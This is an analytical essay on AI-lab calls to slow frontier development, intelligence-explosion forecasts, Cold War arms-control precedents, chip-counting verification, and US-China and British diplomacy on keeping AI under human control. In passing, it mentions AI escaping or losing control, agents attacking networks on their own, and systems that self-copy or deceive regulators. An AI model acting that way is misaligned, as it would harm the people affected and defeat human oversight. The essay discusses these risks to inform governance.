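The people who build AI have begun to ask for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who agreed that AI needed to slow down.

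Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe, not that they stop. He thinks a pause would have been almost useless in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers need to study. Now that models do show them, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

He ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little of its strategic advantage. That is plausible if its rival also slows down, but much less so if the rival cheats.

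Later in September, more than 20 researchers explained why they thought the matter urgent. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could soon do most AI research and compress years of progress into months. Their forecast depends on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI provides more research labour, but each further advance is harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, but fades if r is below 1 because the added labour doesn't make up for the growing difficulty.

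Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues fear that people would lose control of AI and that whoever controlled it could escape the usual checks on power. They want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and governments to develop ways to constrain the acceleration before it begins.

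The authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but all of them wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). In October, two other authors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body, as The News International reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

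The call is good evidence that some rivals believe they share an interest in restraint. Altman had already said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But people in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely ask for joint restraint and keep racing until they get it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by staff, acknowledged that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Large companies may also find new rules easier to follow than small ones do.

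Actions that cost money are more convincing. By late September, Stan reports, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. It had also put off going public that year while it worked on safety. Anthropic promised to admit the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators alone do not slow a company down, and Amodei's plan postpones limits on the speed of progress until other companies agree to them.

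## The record of rivals: arms control and the US-China talks on AI

The heads of AI companies can ask for a slower pace, but only governments could make companies in rival countries keep to it. The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements of this kind while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They kept some of those agreements and broke others.

### What the Cold War rivals agreed

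During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a way to end the crisis. A tougher message arrived before Washington had answered. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the "hotline". In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying towards the fighting.

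A hotline is among the easiest things for enemies to agree on, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war and neither has to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

Limits on nuclear tests took much longer. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. Testing moved underground and went on for decades.

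In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. President Ronald Reagan's government said the Soviets had probably broken the limit. Some of the evidence came from a misunderstanding of how rock carries shock waves. The waves weaken less on their way from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than from the American one in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger on distant instruments than an American one of the same size. Bad verification can therefore lead to false accusations as well as missed violations.

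The two governments settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August and measured an American explosion, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan in September and measured a Soviet one. The Americans preferred to measure explosions with a cable lowered into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed reveals the size of the explosion. Instruments that close to a bomb might also pick up clues to its design, so the negotiators agreed on equipment to block those signals. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

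This is an encouraging precedent for AI because the experts worked out how to measure one number without revealing other information. But this took them until 1988, 14 years after the treaty was signed, and by then relations between the two governments had greatly improved.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers worried that germs might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons the year before. The resulting convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons but allows research for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors, but a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council,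 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official guardians, along with Britain and the United States. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons under the cover of making medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. It was the largest biological weapons programme in history, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union had signed the convention.

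In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied doing any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US government says Russia still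 has an offensive programme.

Soviet officials seem to have had two reasons for cheating. Many believed the Americans were cheating too, because they could not imagine anyone giving up such weapons voluntarily. And a secret arsenal would be worth more once other countries had disarmed. The first reason is a trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance might have removed only the first motive. Even the American government did not fully control its agencies. In 1975 Congress learned that a CIA official had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered it destroyed.

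Soviet leaders had good reason to fear an epidemic of drug-resistant plague or smallpox, which would not have stopped at their border. They evidently thought they could have the weapons and avoid an accident. A government might reason the same way about AI. It could sincerely want nobody to lose control of AI and sign an agreement to that effect, yet continue its own work in secret because it trusts its engineers. It could also easily hide that work in civilian companies, as the Soviet Union hid its weapons work in civilian institutes.

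Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and endanger military and commercial secrets. The treaty on chemical weapons does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Syria joined that treaty and kept using chemical weapons, so inspections do not guarantee compliance, but inspectors helped expose the attacks.

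### Why successful arms control is rare

The American complaint in 2001 is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals rarely agree not to build weapons, even though building them often leaves both sides with less money and the same balance of power as before. They argue that each side must see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is keeping the agreement, but what it sees may also help it attack. An agreement is possible only if some amount of inspection is enough to reassure one side without exposing the other.

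Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying would also expose it to attack. Iraq in the 1990s had to prove that it had given up its banned weapons, but its leader, Saddam Hussein, feared that inspectors would tell the Americans where to bomb. He had some reason to, because the United States used information from the inspections to choose targets in 1998. By contrast, when the superpowers limited long-range missiles in 1972, each could already count the other's silos from satellites, so checking exposed almost nothing new.

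Vaynman and Volpe add, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), that agreements are especially difficult when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors who can't tell the versions apart have to examine both, and when the technology is widespread, that exposes many secrets. AI has both properties. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, and often the same model does both jobs.

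In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears asks why governments respond so weakly to dangers that threaten everyone. He argues that leaders usually interpret such dangers as threats to their own nation. He calls the alternative "macrosecuritization", in which states accept that something threatens humanity as a whole and take extraordinary measures against it. Macrosecuritization depends on the great powers agreeing, but rivalry makes each of them suspect that the others' appeals to humanity are a cover for national advantage.

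In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the inspections afterwards. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed in the meantime. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Both governments understood the danger to humanity quite well, so better information about it would probably not have saved the plan.

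Sears's argument is less convincing as a general law, because governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under a 1987 treaty. But no army depended on those chemicals, and substitutes were soon available. AI is closer to nuclear weapons in these respects.

### Could anyone check how a rival trains its AI?

Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use as much electricity as a town. Most proposals for verification therefore begin with the chips. Yonadav Shavit set out one of the first in detail in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is the name of an AI model.)

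1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on, in a form that reveals nothing by itself.
2. The developer keeps a full log of how it trained its models.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that their records match the log, and that the training in the log was within the rules.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

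Random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a small fraction of a country's chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, to break the rules. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random would miss all the misused chips with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. But this works only for chips the inspector knows about. If the 1,000 chips are in an undeclared building, the inspector could check every chip on the list and find no violation.

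In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches to verification that could back one another up. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. They think these approaches could eventually let states verify rules on large-scale AI without giving up their secrets. However, much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a government determined to defeat it. The Soviet case is a good argument for including people, since Pasechnik revealed more than any satellite had.

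The sceptics' best point is that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 64,000 chips now would take 1,000 in four years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Trained models are even harder to find, because a thief or a cheat can copy them onto a few disks.

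How well an agreement can be verified also depends on what it forbids. Counting chips could show that nobody is training an enormous model. It would be much less useful for checking a limit on recursive self-improvement, because AI that does research may run thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary work. Anything inspectors learn about a data centre's location and wiring would also help their government sabotage it, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

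Verification of large training runs is probably feasible within some years, if governments fund the work and the chips can still be counted, but nobody could put it in place by next spring. An agreement made before verification is ready would have to rely on trust, spying, or promises that don't need checking.

### From Geneva to Washington

The American and Chinese governments have so far made only promises of that last kind. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that misuse or loss of control of AI could do catastrophic harm (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul, though the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI.

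On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, since this was already its policy, and it would be very hard for either side to check that the other was complying. The statement also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still report incoming missiles and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to decide.

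But neither side had anything obvious to gain from breaking the promise, because a leader who hands control of his nuclear weapons to a machine gives up power as well as safety. That makes the promise more believable than the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention.

The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office, and resumed after he visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese spokesman's announcement that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Differences between the two governments' accounts of the visit are a reason to read such announcements carefully. The White House listed an agreement on the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but Chinese statements did not affirm it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*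 (2026). Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this proposal with Trump's public statements. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always be under human control,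 according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Trump sounds quite different in China's account of the private talks. According to that account, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), he called AI a matter for "the future of humanity" and wanted more cooperation. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the public heard this version from China's foreign ministry, which had a reason to favor it.

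China and the United States published their written results on 25 and 26 September. China's list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet announces the same dialogue and channel. It also states that the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), though the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

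Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether Washington would have to call if a company in California discovered that its AI agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network. A line is also useful only if somebody answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but cites analysts who think the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

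### Shenzhen, and the chips

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's published account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but none specifically on AI, and it does not mention the incident channel.

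American officials described more than that. Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

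| Meeting | What governments published | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both: people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both: an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: Xi called for AI to remain under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: people must take part in military decisions |

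Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Only the first rule would forbid a drone that picks its own target, or a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve. Hardly any general would object to the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

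Four days before the meeting, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The new rule is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Treasury, which proposed the incident notifications, helped to write the rule, so it was also working to slow China's AI down.

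Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories have to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition does not affect the agreement on military AI. History partly supports him, since Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties with it. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to strain relations. The restrictions may also make verification harder, because inspectors can count chips most easily if a few known factories make them all. Only China's government can trace chips made in Chinese factories, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own.

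### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

Xi said in September that the two countries may compete but should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. So for Beijing, cooperation on AI includes access to the technology, while Washington wants to discuss safety and still restrict chips. Pakistan's government, a Chinese partner, told the UN Security Council that countries must not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology.

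In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation offers poorer countries a share in AI, mostly through open-weight models, which conflicts with the aim of keeping AI under control.

Chinese scholars tend to be hopeful about talks and critical of American motives. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), published after the Beijing summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the meeting had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that bad relations between the two countries were making the risks harder to manage. She also defended open models, arguing that more people can examine them for faults. Commentators in Chinese state media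 were more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the race, and that further restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement in Beijing in 2024 proposing "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive their regulators. Scientists can speak this plainly because their statements bind nobody, but private scientists have prepared the way for governments before. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site, two years before the governments' official experiment.

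China's official documents also mention loss of control. A national AI safety framework from September 2025 added a principle of preventing it. The framework was written for domestic use, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech in Washington.

In the Chinese account of the September talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. By the standard of China's rules for AI services, misuse includes a dissident using a chatbot to plan a strike, as well as the terrorism Americans may have in mind. An agreement against misuse could therefore help an autocrat unless it names the uses it covers, such as making biological weapons.

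### What rivals could share without helping each other

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground by comparing 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, reading each in its original language. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. The overlap was strong on making AI systems reliable and on telling users how those systems work.

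Those subjects are safe, but they aren't the ones that matter most to the risk of catastrophe. The documents date from 2024 or earlier and include Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since cancelled. The two governments can also use the same words about reliability and mean different things, as they did with stability. The study is most useful as a list of topics officials could start discussing without a quarrel.

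*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk that joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm. It judges shared protocols for handling AI safely and research on verification to be among the more suitable areas. Neither side would trust a monitoring device that its rival had built alone, so a device is more useful to both if they design it together.

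Other subjects are riskier. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus partly shows what that help would involve. Alignment methods would make a rival's AI less likely to escape, but also better at fighting or censorship.

The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not set them off. American officials made the general idea public, partly because they hoped the Soviets would copy it. A lock on a Soviet bomb protected Americans from an unauthorised launch without making an authorised one any more dangerous. The closest equivalents in AI are probably protection against the theft of models and ways to shut down out-of-control agents.

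### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and intends to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

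The G20 is a sensible place to try, since its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Disclosure to all of them would also help countries that an American or Chinese incident might harm but that have no hotline to either capital. Without independent checks, the compact would resemble the biological convention, which Britain also proposed. But those checks would be difficult to secure, because they would need the consent of President Trump, who rejects global control of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that he still held this view on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

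Britain has not yet passed a general AI law. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wants international principles to come first. Waiting for them avoids burdening British companies alone, but it gives other governments little evidence that Britain would accept the checks it is asking of them.

### Shared interest or cheap talk?

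Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it binds nobody and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Such statements can still be useful. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that he will keep left, the other can believe him, because neither gains from a crash. Promises to hold back in an AI race are less believable. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, even a state that has decided to build superintelligence does better if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise as an honest state. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about trust dilemmas in general.

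Xi's and Trump's statements about human control of AI are mostly weak evidence of their intentions, because both would probably say the same things if they intended to race. Neither president has slowed a laboratory, accepted inspections or published limits. Trump's statements have also been inconsistent.

The incident channel is more promising, because each government has a selfish reason to use it. If American AI agents attacked Chinese networks by themselves, Washington would want Beijing to know at once that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe the denial, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The channel would therefore work much better if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to share, such as the agents' logs.

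The record is evidence of a real but narrow shared interest. Rivals have agreed where neither would gain by cheating, as on avoiding accidental war and not letting machines launch nuclear weapons. They have not agreed on anything that would slow either side down. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this pattern even if both governments badly want to slow down, because there is no way yet to check that the other side is complying. So we can't tell from the lack of a stronger agreement whether the leaders don't care enough or don't trust each other enough.

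Actions that only a sincere government would take could help show which of these explanations is right. One would be to pay for verification research and let the rival's scientists join it. Another would be to run an AI version of the 1988 experiment. Each country would train a harmless model while the other's experts tried to measure how much computing power it used. This would reveal little and delay neither country, so a government that refused even this would be hard to believe when it said it wanted AI kept under control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
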